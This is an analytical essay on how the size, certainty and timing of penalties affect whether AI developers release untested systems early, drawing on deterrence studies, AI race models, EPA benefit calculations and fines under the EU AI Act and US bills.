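Dread could explain why a delay sometimes deters. In the paper's model, a punishment F that comes one round after the offence costs the cheater δF for the punishment itself and γF for the dread of it. Here δ is the weight he gives to something one round away, and γ measures how strongly he feels it in advance. If the punishment comes three rounds after the offence, the cost is

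δ³F + (γ³ + δγ² + δ²γ)F.

Discounting makes the first term smaller than before, but he now feels dread in three rounds instead of one. With δ = 0.9, the delay raises the total cost from 1.40F to 1.48F if dread is strong (γ = 0.5) and lowers it from 1.10F to 0.94F if dread is weak (γ = 0.2).

But this model doesn't fit the results either. If dread were strong enough to make the longest delay effective, subjects who already knew they faced punishment three rounds later should have cheated less than those punished at once, but they cheated more. The paper recommends that punishment be either swift or delayed and accompanied by uncertainty. Yet it also suggests that the delay alone probably explains the strong deterrence in the last group. That is hard to reconcile with the second group, which faced only a shorter delay and cheated the most.

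The evidence is also thin. Each group had between 66 and 85 people, and the differences between the third group and the two that cheated least were only marginally significant. All subjects received their money at the end of the session, so the fine itself was never delayed. The experimenters chose this design partly to keep discounting out of the results. The experiment therefore shows how people feel about waiting a few minutes, not how a company values a fine due in six years.

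Dread of a penalty matters less for a company than for a person awaiting trial. In the invented example, the people deciding would hold the system back only if they valued that dread at more than $84 million, and the company would pay the penalty. But a company can bear other costs while it waits, since lenders may charge it more or investors may pay less for its shares while a large case is open. Those costs begin only when outsiders learn of the case, so they don't shorten the years before anyone traces the harm.

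### Slow courts in England and Wales

In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues looked for the effect of speed outside the laboratory. They compared 41 of the 43 police force areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. They measured certainty by the share of crimes the police solved, severity by the average prison sentence, and swiftness by the average number of days from an offence to the end of the court case (104 for theft). They controlled for permanent differences between areas and changes common to all of them, and compared each year's crime with the previous year's enforcement.

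Where the wait was 10% longer (about ten days for theft), theft was 0.5 to 0.7% higher the following year. Longer waits had no significant effect on burglary or violence. A 10% higher detection rate, such as a rise from 22% to 24%, was associated with 2 to 3% less theft. Longer sentences reduced burglary but had no significant effect on theft.

The effect on theft is small, but it is too large for ordinary discounting to explain. At 15% a year, ten more days of delay would remove less than half a percent of a punishment's present value. If a sentence 10% longer did not measurably reduce theft, that loss should not measurably increase it. Thieves may be much less patient than companies. Slow courts may also punish less reliably, because witnesses forget and evidence deteriorates, so the measured effect may partly reflect the certainty of punishment as well as its speed.

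Abramovaite and colleagues corrected for the possibility that high crime lowers the detection rate by overloading the police. They made no such correction for waiting times, which they thought depended mostly on things like court administration and absent witnesses. If more theft slows the courts, some of the link between waiting times and theft may come from theft making the waits longer. The data are averages for whole police areas, so they can't show that any individual thief knew how long the courts were taking. The link with theft was also one of only a few significant results among the nine the study tested.

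### What one factory's fine does to its neighbours

Studies of pollution are closer to the case of AI developers, because the offenders are companies and researchers can observe general deterrence. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the American evidence and concludes that inspections and sanctions substantially reduce later violations, both at the targeted plant and at others. One study found that steel mills were 32% more likely to comply if they had faced enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency in the previous two years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*.

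Fining one plant can greatly reduce violations at others. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the study could count violations whether or not a regulator had acted on them. One additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

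Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Regulators punished few of the violations they knew about, so each mill had to guess how likely a fine was. A neighbour's fine showed that the regulator was willing to impose one. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. These results are a reason to doubt that the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" will deter other developers unless some end in a fine.

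The mills reported their own pollution, so some of the apparent improvement could be false reporting by companies more afraid of fines. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing the compliance rates mills reported with and without an inspector present. After a fine, the two rates were not significantly different. Employees also had reason to report truthfully, because lying to the regulator could send them to prison, while the company paid the fines for pollution.

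A newer study, *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017), used monthly records from several hundred large American manufacturers. It found that penalties reduced pollution at other plants under the same state regulator, including plants in different industries, but increased it at plants in the same industry and area that answered to another state's regulator. When a plant under pressure produces less, its competitors produce more, and those with no new reason to fear a fine pollute more as they expand. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this could cancel as much as 70% of the reduction at other plants within the state.

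An AI developer that delays a release after a rival is fined could likewise lose customers to a company that the regulator can't reach. The problem should be smaller in the EU, because the AI Act covers providers that sell there wherever they are based.

### Applying the evidence to AI developers

None of these studies compares penalties that arrive after one year with those that arrive after six. The table shows how much each delay would reduce a penalty's value at the developer's 15% rate.

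| Evidence | Delay compared | Present value lost at 15% a year | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* | A few rounds of a game | None | Most cheating at middling delays |
| Abramovaite and colleagues | About 10 extra days | Under 0.5% | 0.5 to 0.7% more theft |
| Dušek and Traxler | Up to about 100 days | Under 4% | None on speeding; 7 to 9% less on-time payment |
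| Invented example | 6 years | 57% | Nobody has measured it |

The theory and the experiments mostly concern different lengths of delay. Discounting predicts almost no effect over weeks and a large one over years, so it is consistent with the speed-camera study, which found no effect on speeding over weeks. That finding conflicts with Beccaria's claim and with the views of the surveyed scholars, who expected even a month to matter. A fair test of discounting would need companies that face similar fines from fast and slow regulators and know about the difference in speed before they decide.

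The evidence suggests that delay can also weaken the threat by making a penalty seem less certain. Drivers who got late tickets were less likely to pay on time, and the paper mills adjusted to what they saw happen to others. AI developers have seen Italy's fine on OpenAI overturned in court and Clearview's fines go unpaid. In the invented example, a developer that discounts at the government bond rate values the expected penalty at $372 million and waits to release the system. If the six-year delay also leads its executives to put the chance of ever paying below 81%, the value drops below $300 million and they release it.

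The paper industry's lesson is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. Mills report their discharges every month, so a regulator finds most violations without looking for them, whereas an AI developer may not know that its system has done harm. Mills also operate under the same limits for years, so they can use a neighbour's fine to judge their own risk in the coming month. An AI developer considering a single release that would gain it $300 million may learn of a rival's fine only after it has collected the money.

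A late penalty lets a developer that releases repeatedly keep breaking the rules until it arrives, whether or not the developer discounts future penalties. In Říčany, drivers slowed down as much after a late ticket as after a prompt one, but they kept speeding until it came. A developer that released a new system without testing every six months would have released twelve before a ruling on the first arrived in year six. Even if the ruling changed its behaviour completely, it would come too late to affect those twelve releases or any rival that had been waiting to see whether the authority would act.

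## The gain from deploying first

The first-mover gain is the extra profit a firm makes by deploying before its rivals. In the invented example, this gain has been $300 million so far. AI companies often argue that a lab that slows down may lose its place in the market for good. If they are right, the gain is much larger.

### What the gain consists of

The gain from deploying first has three parts. The first is earlier sales, which give the developer six months of revenue it would otherwise have missed and its customers six months' use of the system. The second is a lasting lead, because money and feedback from early users help the developer build a better next system. The third is business taken from rivals. For example, a hospital that would have bought a competitor's system buys the developer's and stays with it, so the developer gains what the competitor loses.

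Suppose a lasting lead raises the developer's total gain in the invented example from $300 million to $1.2 billion, divided as follows.

| Part of the gain | Worth to the developer | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sales | $300 million | $300 million |
| Better later systems | $100 million | $100 million |
| Business taken from rivals | $800 million | $0 |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $400 million |

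A prompt and certain penalty equal to the $5 billion harm still has an expected cost of $500 million, but it no longer deters the developer, who now expects a net gain of $700 million from releasing early. Society's expected loss is $100 million, because early release brings it a gain of $400 million and an expected harm of $500 million.

The firm's whole gain shouldn't be counted as a gain to society here, as it usually is, because two-thirds of it is a rival's loss. Real figures would be much harder to divide between the two. A company that wins customers with a better product also benefits those customers, and the law doesn't normally charge companies for winning them. The objection here is to winning customers by skipping a test that a more careful rival ran.

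### When the fine should follow the gain

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue for basing fines on the harm rather than the gain because authorities make mistakes. In the original example, the gain is $300 million and the developer has a 10% chance of paying, so a penalty based on the gain would be $3 billion. If the court underestimates the gain by a tenth, the penalty is $2.7 billion, its expected cost is $270 million, and the developer releases. If the court instead bases the penalty on the harm and underestimates that by a tenth, the penalty is $4.5 billion and its expected cost is $450 million, which still deters the developer.

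This argument applies when the harm is much larger than the gain. If the gain is $1.2 billion and the expected harm is $500 million, a penalty equal to the harm won't stop the release, even if the court measures the harm perfectly. A penalty imposed only if the harm happens must exceed $12 billion to stop it. If the developer pays six years later and discounts at 15%, the penalty must exceed $27.8 billion, far more than most laws allow.

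A fine for the dangerous act itself could be much smaller, as with the shipper's substandard tank. If the law required the six months of testing, a certain and immediate fine of just over $1.2 billion for skipping it would deter the developer, and so would one of $2.8 billion paid six years later. Because the release would be public, the authority would only have to check whether the developer had run the tests first. But legislators would have to decide which tests to require.

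According to its *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected a commenter's proposal to fine violators either their gain or the damage they caused, whichever was less. The agency argued that this rule would give a company a reason to break the law whenever it expected to gain more than the measurable damage, and would put companies that had paid to comply at a disadvantage. It also thought environmental damage was too hard to price in most cases.

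The EPA's outside advisers were more willing than the agency to base penalties on harm. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage Economic Benefit Advisory Panel* (2005) recommended setting the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment when a rule's purpose is economic efficiency. It also noted that the agency's penalty calculations left out the probability of detection.

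For AI releases, a sensible rule would set the penalty at the larger of the harm and the gain, then raise it to account for violators who escape. This would deter some early releases that are worth their risk, because an authority can rarely tell how much of the gain came at rivals' expense. The loss is modest if the alternative is a six-month wait, but larger if the system would save lives in the meantime.

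### A race in which the disaster cancels out

The $1.2 billion figure treats rivals as passive, but they may be deciding whether to release at the same moment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability q, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The follower gets a share S of the system's value. The payoffs are

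Leader: (1 − S) × qV − (1 − q) × D − I

Follower: S × qV − (1 − q) × D.

Each player bears the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q) × D, whether it leads or follows, so D does not affect its choice between the two. It prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × q).

Suppose the system is worth $1.5 billion and costs $1 billion to deploy, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each player $5 billion, and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose $150 million and the follower $500 million, so both players want to lead. If the disaster would instead cost each player $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $4.65 billion and the follower $5 billion, so leading is still better by the same $350 million.

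Tan calls this range of values, where leading loses money but following loses more, the "suicide region". The region widens as the disaster gets worse. In the example with a $5 billion disaster, players race for any system worth more than $1.11 billion, although leading is profitable only above $1.67 billion. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the system was worth $2.22 billion.

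A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry, because it expects its lead to lower the chance of disaster. This reason becomes stronger the worse the disaster would be. Tan therefore doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

These results depend on the assumption that the follower can do nothing about the risk. If one player waits, the other deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. A player that knew its rival was two years behind could safely spend six months testing, and Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would allow this until the rival drew close. Tan also contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race before the race begins. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage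 of being first.

The second assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got a quarter of the system's value in the example, the players would race only above $2.22 billion, the planner's threshold. With equal shares, neither would have a reason to hurry. One way to share the value is a windfall clause, which commits the winner to distribute part of its profits.

A fine on the leader does not cancel out, because the follower doesn't pay it. Tan finds that a private liability of 2D, or $10 billion in the example, would bring the players' threshold up to the planner's. If the leader pays that sum six years later and discounts at 15%, the threshold is only $1.59 billion. The late penalty still prevents some releases, but the leader would deploy a system worth $1.8 billion, which it would have held back under a prompt penalty. A crackdown on the whole industry after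 a disaster would not deter anyone in this model, because a company that had waited would suffer from it too.

Tan proposes making the leader post the money before it deploys, in escrow or through a bond. The leader forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The authority then doesn't have to collect after a disaster, when the company may be bankrupt or, if the disaster is large enough, there may be no one left to pay. Tan concedes that no company or government could post 2D for a global catastrophe but argues that smaller sums would still help.

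The collateral may not need to be so large. In Tan's text, the leader forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, but the equation multiplies it by the chance of disaster, as if the leader lost it only when the system turned out to be unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, the collateral only has to equal the expected loss to both players. In the example, that is $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

### A race among three labs

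Tan's players either win or lose, whereas companies compete for market share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A lab that moves more slowly reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

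Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (W × p + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the cumulative hazard (the total risk built up over the period), averaged across the labs. The second discounts the lab's value by its arrival date T, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the last factor, W is a commercial prize for market leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys this value for every lab.

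A lab is more likely to win if it deploys before its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. If a lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, it has a 55% chance of winning.

Gan then works out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. The answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × g,

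where N is the number of labs, κ (0.075) measures how much a head start matters and g (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs this comes to 8.3% a month, meaning that the delay must cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for customers. Labs that followed a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint value, would accept any delay that cut the hazard by 0.25%, since the prize goes to one of them at any speed.

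| | Three labs racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

Most of the incentive to hurry in this model comes from business that labs take from each other. A month's head start raises one lab's expected value by about 2.5% through better odds of winning the prize, but by only 0.25% through earlier income.

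That ten-to-one ratio is mostly an assumption. Gan set the racing labs' research share at 50% and then chose κ to produce it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. Both figures are averages, because the share depends on whether one removes the contest or the shared danger first.

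Gan's model has no penalties, but a fine after the catastrophe would have no effect in it, because the labs would have nothing left to lose. An authority would have to charge the labs for speed instead. By Gan's formulas, a charge of about 2.7% of a lab's expected value for every month it saved would slow three racing labs to the pace of the common rule. If the labs paid six years later, the charge would have to be about 3.2% at the model's discount rate of 3% a year, or 6.2% at 15%.

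The charge would also have to apply to all three labs. If one lab alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

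### Does being first last?

Both models assume that arriving first gives a long-lasting advantage. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, disputes this for countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead that rivals will erase within months.

The main evidence is the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private investment in AI.

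Abiri gives several reasons for the rapid catch-up. Training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

These figures are almost two years old, and part of the fall on MMLU is probably because the best models had little room left to improve on the test. The figures also measure model quality, whereas a company's profits depend on its customers, and rivals can match a product without winning back its users.

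Abiri also sets out the case for a lasting advantage. The largest data centers cost so much that few companies can copy them, export controls keep the best chips from some competitors, and businesses find it expensive to replace a model built into their software. Microsoft, for instance, has built an AI assistant into its Office programs, which have more than 400 million paid seats. But it had most of those customers before it added the assistant, so this example shows the value of being established more than the value of releasing first. Neither Abiri nor Gan measures how long customers stay with the company that releases first, which the developer in the invented example would need to know.

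Suppose the lead's $900 million arrives at $25 million a month for three years. If rivals catch up after 13 months, the period over which the Chatbot Arena gap shrank, the lead is worth $325 million and the total gain is $625 million. That still exceeds the $500 million expected cost of a prompt penalty, which would deter only if the lead disappeared within eight months.

Rapid catch-up also makes waiting riskier. A developer can test for six months and still be first if its rivals are two years behind, but not if they are four months behind. Short leads therefore lower the value of being first but raise the chance that a careful company will come second. Executives decide whether to wait based on how long they believe their lead is, whether or not they are right.

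### How the EPA takes back a violator's savings

Regulators in other fields have long calculated how much violators gained. Since 1984, EPA policy has been that a civil penalty should recover at least the violator's economic benefit. The agency adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation, because a company that only returns its gain is no worse off than if it had complied.

The EPA calculates the benefit with a computer program called BEN. *Economic Benefit & Using the BEN Model in RCRA Cases* (Smith-Watts, 2021), a training presentation for state officials, gives the example of a company that spends $1.1 million on pollution equipment in year 5, although the law required it in year 0, and pays the penalty in year 7. The example has no interest rate, so the figures below use 7.5% a year, the rate implied by a BEN run shown in the same training session.

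1. BEN removes inflation to find what the equipment would have cost on time. According to the notes in Faust (2021), in *Economic Benefits Assessment for States' Hazardous Waste Enforcement Cases*, this was $1 million.
2. It discounts the $1.1 million that the company actually spent from year 5 to year 0, which gives $766,000.
3. It subtracts the second figure from the first. By paying late, the company gained $234,000 in year-0 money.
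4. It compounds that gain for seven years, to the date of the penalty, which gives $388,000.

The BEN run itself gave a gain of $284,753 in year 0 and $472,607 in year 7, using different figures and allowing for tax.

The fourth step deals with delay in the same way as prejudgment interest, so a company whose money earns 7.5% gains nothing by stalling.

### The dispute over BEN's interest rate

Over long periods, the interest rate can matter more than the original saving. BEN once used the return shareholders expect, which the agency put at 18.1% around 1990. Fuhrman (1991), in *The Role of EPA's BEN Model in Establishing Civil Penalties*, objected that this greatly overstated what companies had gained. A firm that saved $1 million at the start of 1980 would owe about $6.5 million by mid-1990 at 18%, but only $1.7 million at 5%, roughly the after-tax return on short-term government debt.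 Fuhrman, a consultant who had worked as an economist at the agency, drew on the argument in research about damages that a victim deprived of an asset is also spared the risk of owning it, and so should receive only a risk-free return.

The EPA later switched to the company's overall cost of capital, which is usually lower. Critics still wanted a risk-free rate for past years. The EPA replied in 2005 that damages are meant to compensate a victim, whereas a penalty is meant to remove a violator's gain and deter others. Companies cannot borrow as cheaply as the US Treasury, so a penalty that grows at the Treasury's rate leaves them with a profit.

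The agency illustrated this with a company that buys $10 million of equipment a year late and has a cost of capital of 10%. The delay is worth $519,767 to it at the outset. BEN sets a penalty of $571,744 a year later, which is worth exactly $519,767 at the outset, so the company gains nothing. If the penalty grew at a risk-free 2.6%, the company would keep $34,966. (The notice prints $48,480, which does not match its own figures.)

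The agency has the better argument, since it is trying to influence a company's decision and the company doesn't use the Treasury's rate to make that decision. By the same logic, though, BEN's rate may be too low, because many companies demand about 15% from new projects, well above their cost of capital. At 15%, the five-year delay in the training example is worth $453,000 at the outset, while the $388,000 penalty in year 7 is worth only $146,000. The company would still keep about two-thirds of its gain.

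### What BEN leaves out

BEN counts only the costs a company delayed or avoided, and assumes its revenue would have been the same if it had obeyed the law. The EPA calls any extra revenue from breaking the law "illegal competitive advantage" or "wrongful profits". One example from Smith-Watts is selling a product without the required regulatory clearance. BEN can't calculate these profits, and EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, updated in 2025, still describes it as covering only delayed or avoided spending.

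For an early AI release, this leaves out nearly all of the gain. Suppose the skipped tests in the invented example would have cost $20 million to run. BEN would count that $20 million, which grows to $31 million by year six at 7.5% a year, but not the $1.2 billion first-mover gain.

The agency can still pursue wrongful profits case by case, and its advisers saw no inherent reason why BEN could not include revenue. They wanted the agency to ask how much a company's profits rose because of the violation. For an AI developer, that means estimating what it would have earned if it had tested for six months, which depends on what its rivals would have released in the meantime. Courts accept a "reasonable approximation" but expect officials to explain it. In a 2020 case over a benefit of just $28,159, a judge criticised the agency for submitting BEN's results without the full calculation, but accepted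 the figure.

### Orders to surrender profits or models

Another approach, which US courts call disgorgement, is to make the company hand over what it gained. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to obtain disgorgement, provided the award does not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and goes to the victims.

Requiring a company to return its profit (disgorgement) can't deter it if it might not be caught, and even a company certain to be caught would only break even. The penalty therefore has to include a fine as well, just as the EPA adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation.

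An authority can also take away the product. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, over its use of customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. An order like this removes the sales the company still expects to make, and nobody has to calculate the profit.

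An order to withdraw a system deters less the later it comes. If the developer's lead earns $25 million a month for three years, an order after one year costs it $600 million of the $900 million. An order after six years costs it nothing, because the lead is over and the developer has probably replaced the system. To have any effect, a late order would have to cover the newer systems that the developer built with the old one's data and revenue, and these become harder to identify the longer the case takes.

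## Fines set as a share of revenue

An authority that wants to take back what a company gained from an early release has to estimate what the company would have earned by waiting. European legislators avoid that estimate by linking fines to turnover, the total revenue already shown in a company's accounts.

Fines set at the same percentage of revenue can take very different shares of companies' profits. Suppose a supermarket chain and a software company each have annual revenue of $20 billion, of which the chain keeps 2% as profit and the software company keeps 40%. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, costs the chain eighteen months of profit and the software company about four weeks. Revenue also differs from the gain from the violation and from the harm it did.

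In these laws, revenue determines only the maximum fine. The authority chooses the actual fine, which may be a small fraction of the maximum.

### The levels in the AI Act and the GDPR

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Act's levels of fines as amended in July 2026. The table adds the GDPR's two levels. The cap is normally the higher of the percentage and the fixed amount, but for some smaller firms it is the lower.

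| Law and violation | Share of worldwide turnover | Fixed amount | Who gets the lower amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | €35 million | Small and medium-sized firms |
| GDPR, serious violations | 4% | €20 million | Nobody |
| AI Act, most other rules for AI systems | 3% | €15 million | Small, medium-sized and small mid-cap firms |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | €15 million | Nobody |
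| GDPR, lesser violations | 2% | €10 million | Nobody |
| AI Act, misleading the authorities about AI systems | 1% | €7.5 million | Small, medium-sized and small mid-cap firms |

The small mid-cap category is new. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these firms as too big to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the July amendments cut the maximum fine for most violations from €15 million to €3 million but left it at €35 million for banned practices.

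Providers of general-purpose models got no such relief. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine them only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, a developer could not escape a fine by arguing that it never ran the test that would have revealed the danger, though that argument might work under the Illinois bill.

For AI systems, the Act directs authorities to consider the damage, the size of the firm and any money it gained or saved by breaking the rules. For models, it lists only the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made. Neither the damage nor the gain can raise a fine above the cap.

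The Act bases the percentage on turnover in the "preceding financial year" but doesn't specify which event that year must precede. In EU competition and data protection cases, that event is the authority's decision, not the violation. If the Commission follows the same practice for AI, it may base the fine on turnover from many years after the release. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to ten years after the conduct, provided it keeps investigating, and later if the case goes to court.

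### When revenue grows faster than the discount rate

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a turnover of $20 billion, so a 3% cap limits the fine to $600 million. If the Commission fines it only when the harm happens, the chance of a fine is 10%, and the expected fine is at most $60 million even if the fine is immediate. That is at most a fifth of the $300 million gain from releasing now.

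Now suppose the decision comes in year six and turnover has grown to $100 billion by then. The cap is $3 billion. Let c be the percentage, R today's turnover, g its yearly growth, and p, r and t the probability, discount rate and delay as before. The present value of an expected fine at the cap is

p × c × R × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t.

Growth from $20 billion to $100 billion in six years is about 31% a year. At a discount rate of 15%, the last factor is 2.16, so the expected cost at release is $130 million. The delay more than doubles the expected cost, whereas it would cut the present value of a fixed penalty by more than half. But $130 million is less than half of the gain. The cap would deter the developer only if turnover reached $231 billion by the decision, which would take growth of 50% a year.

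A lower discount rate would not be enough to make the fine a deterrent. Even with no discounting, a 10% chance of a $3 billion fine is an expected loss of $300 million, which only equals the gain. There is also less reason to use a low rate here. The argument for discounting a penalty at the government bond rate was that its size doesn't depend on how the economy is doing, but a cap based on turnover is highest when the company has done well and can most easily afford the fine.

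Growth also changes who benefits from delay. A developer whose turnover grows by 31% a year wants the decision early, while the cap on the fine is low. Once the authority has decided, the fine is fixed and the developer again gains by paying late. If it appeals and pays in year nine, its expected cost falls from $130 million to $85 million.

These results depend heavily on the 10% chance, which is based on the assumption that developers are fined only if they cause harm. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules even if no harm results, and providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. If skipping six months of tests breaks those rules and a fine at the cap is certain, an immediate fine of $600 million is enough to deter the developer. The same certain fine in year six is worth $1.3 billion at release if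 turnover has grown fivefold, but only $259 million if it hasn't grown.

So a 3% cap could deter this release if the Commission punished the missing tests themselves. With fivefold growth, a 23% chance of a fine at the cap would be enough. But the violation would be hard to prove, because the Act doesn't require every developer to test for six months. The Commission would have to show that the tests the developer did run were inadequate, and the developer would argue that those tests met the standards of the time.

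### Four hard cases

If a start-up with a turnover of €10 million sells an AI system built on another company's model, its fine for most violations is capped at 3% of turnover, or €300,000. If it provides a general-purpose model itself, the cap is €15 million, more than a year's revenue. Both caps may matter little, because a start-up's gain from releasing early often comes from investors. An impressive release might raise the company's value by hundreds of millions with little effect on that year's sales. A company with billions in the bank can also qualify as a small mid-cap, because a low turnover is enough.

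A developer with revenue of $20 billion and costs of $25 billion has no profit, so a fine based on profit would be zero. A fine capped at 3% of revenue could still reach $600 million, which is a clear advantage of using revenue. But managers who already plan to raise $5 billion from investors to cover the year's loss may respond to the fine by raising 12% more.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* applies the 3% cap on fines for model providers to the whole group's turnover. If an AI unit with sales of $200 million belongs to a group with a turnover of $300 billion, the cap is $9 billion, or 45 times the unit's sales. An independent laboratory of the same size faces a cap of €15 million. A parent company could contest Freshfields' reading, because the article on models refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention groups.

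Even if Freshfields is right, an authority is unlikely to fine a small unit anywhere near $9 billion. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million, which was about 2% of LinkedIn's revenue of roughly $16 billion but only 0.14% of the revenue of its owner, Microsoft.

**A firm that shrinks before the ruling.** If the developer's turnover falls from $20 billion to $2 billion by year six, the cap falls to $60 million. At release, a 10% chance of paying that has an expected discounted cost of $2.6 million. Delay therefore helps a shrinking company through both discounting and the lower cap. The company could also reduce its turnover by selling the business that broke the rules. In the 2007 competition case Britannia Alloys, the EU's Court of Justice let the Commission use an earlier year's turnover because the company had sold its business and had no sales in the year before the decision. It isn't clear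 whether a court would allow this for an AI company that still had some sales.

### Fixed sums and daily penalties in the United States

American legislators have mostly set fines in dollars rather than as a share of revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, as the governor signed it in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and takes effect in January 2027. In the invented example, a certain and immediate fine of $1 million would offset one three-hundredth of the gain.

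These laws mainly punish developers that fail to publish safety plans, follow them or report incidents. They might work for that purpose, since publishing a plan costs little, but they can't do much to deter a release that earns $300 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the California law and dropped its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

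Both laws were still on the books in autumn 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted oversight of frontier models, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as still deciding how to implement its law. Congress could override these laws. A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but leave states in control of AI deployment and use, according to Mills.

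Several federal bills would instead set fines by the day. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it.

A daily penalty has an advantage when enforcement is slow, because it grows while the authority investigates. At $250,000 a day, one violation costs $91 million a year. If the developer in the example released without testing and finished the tests six months later, it would owe about $46 million. If it never finished them and paid after six years, it would owe $548 million.

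At a 15% discount rate, the $548 million is worth $237 million at release. The value at release of the accumulated penalty peaks at about $240 million after seven years and then declines, because each further year of discounting reduces it by more than the new daily charges add. A developer that discounts at 15% would therefore release early even if it were certain to pay the maximum for one violation. If the board counted each missing test as a separate violation, two missing tests would be enough to deter it. How the board counts violations could matter more than the daily amount.

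Other bills use different amounts:

- Warner's July 2026 bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day while an unregistered model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at least 21 days before release.
- A House bill on reporting incidents would allow up to $2 million per violation and treat each day as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk (2026).
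- A 2025 bill would charge at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme.

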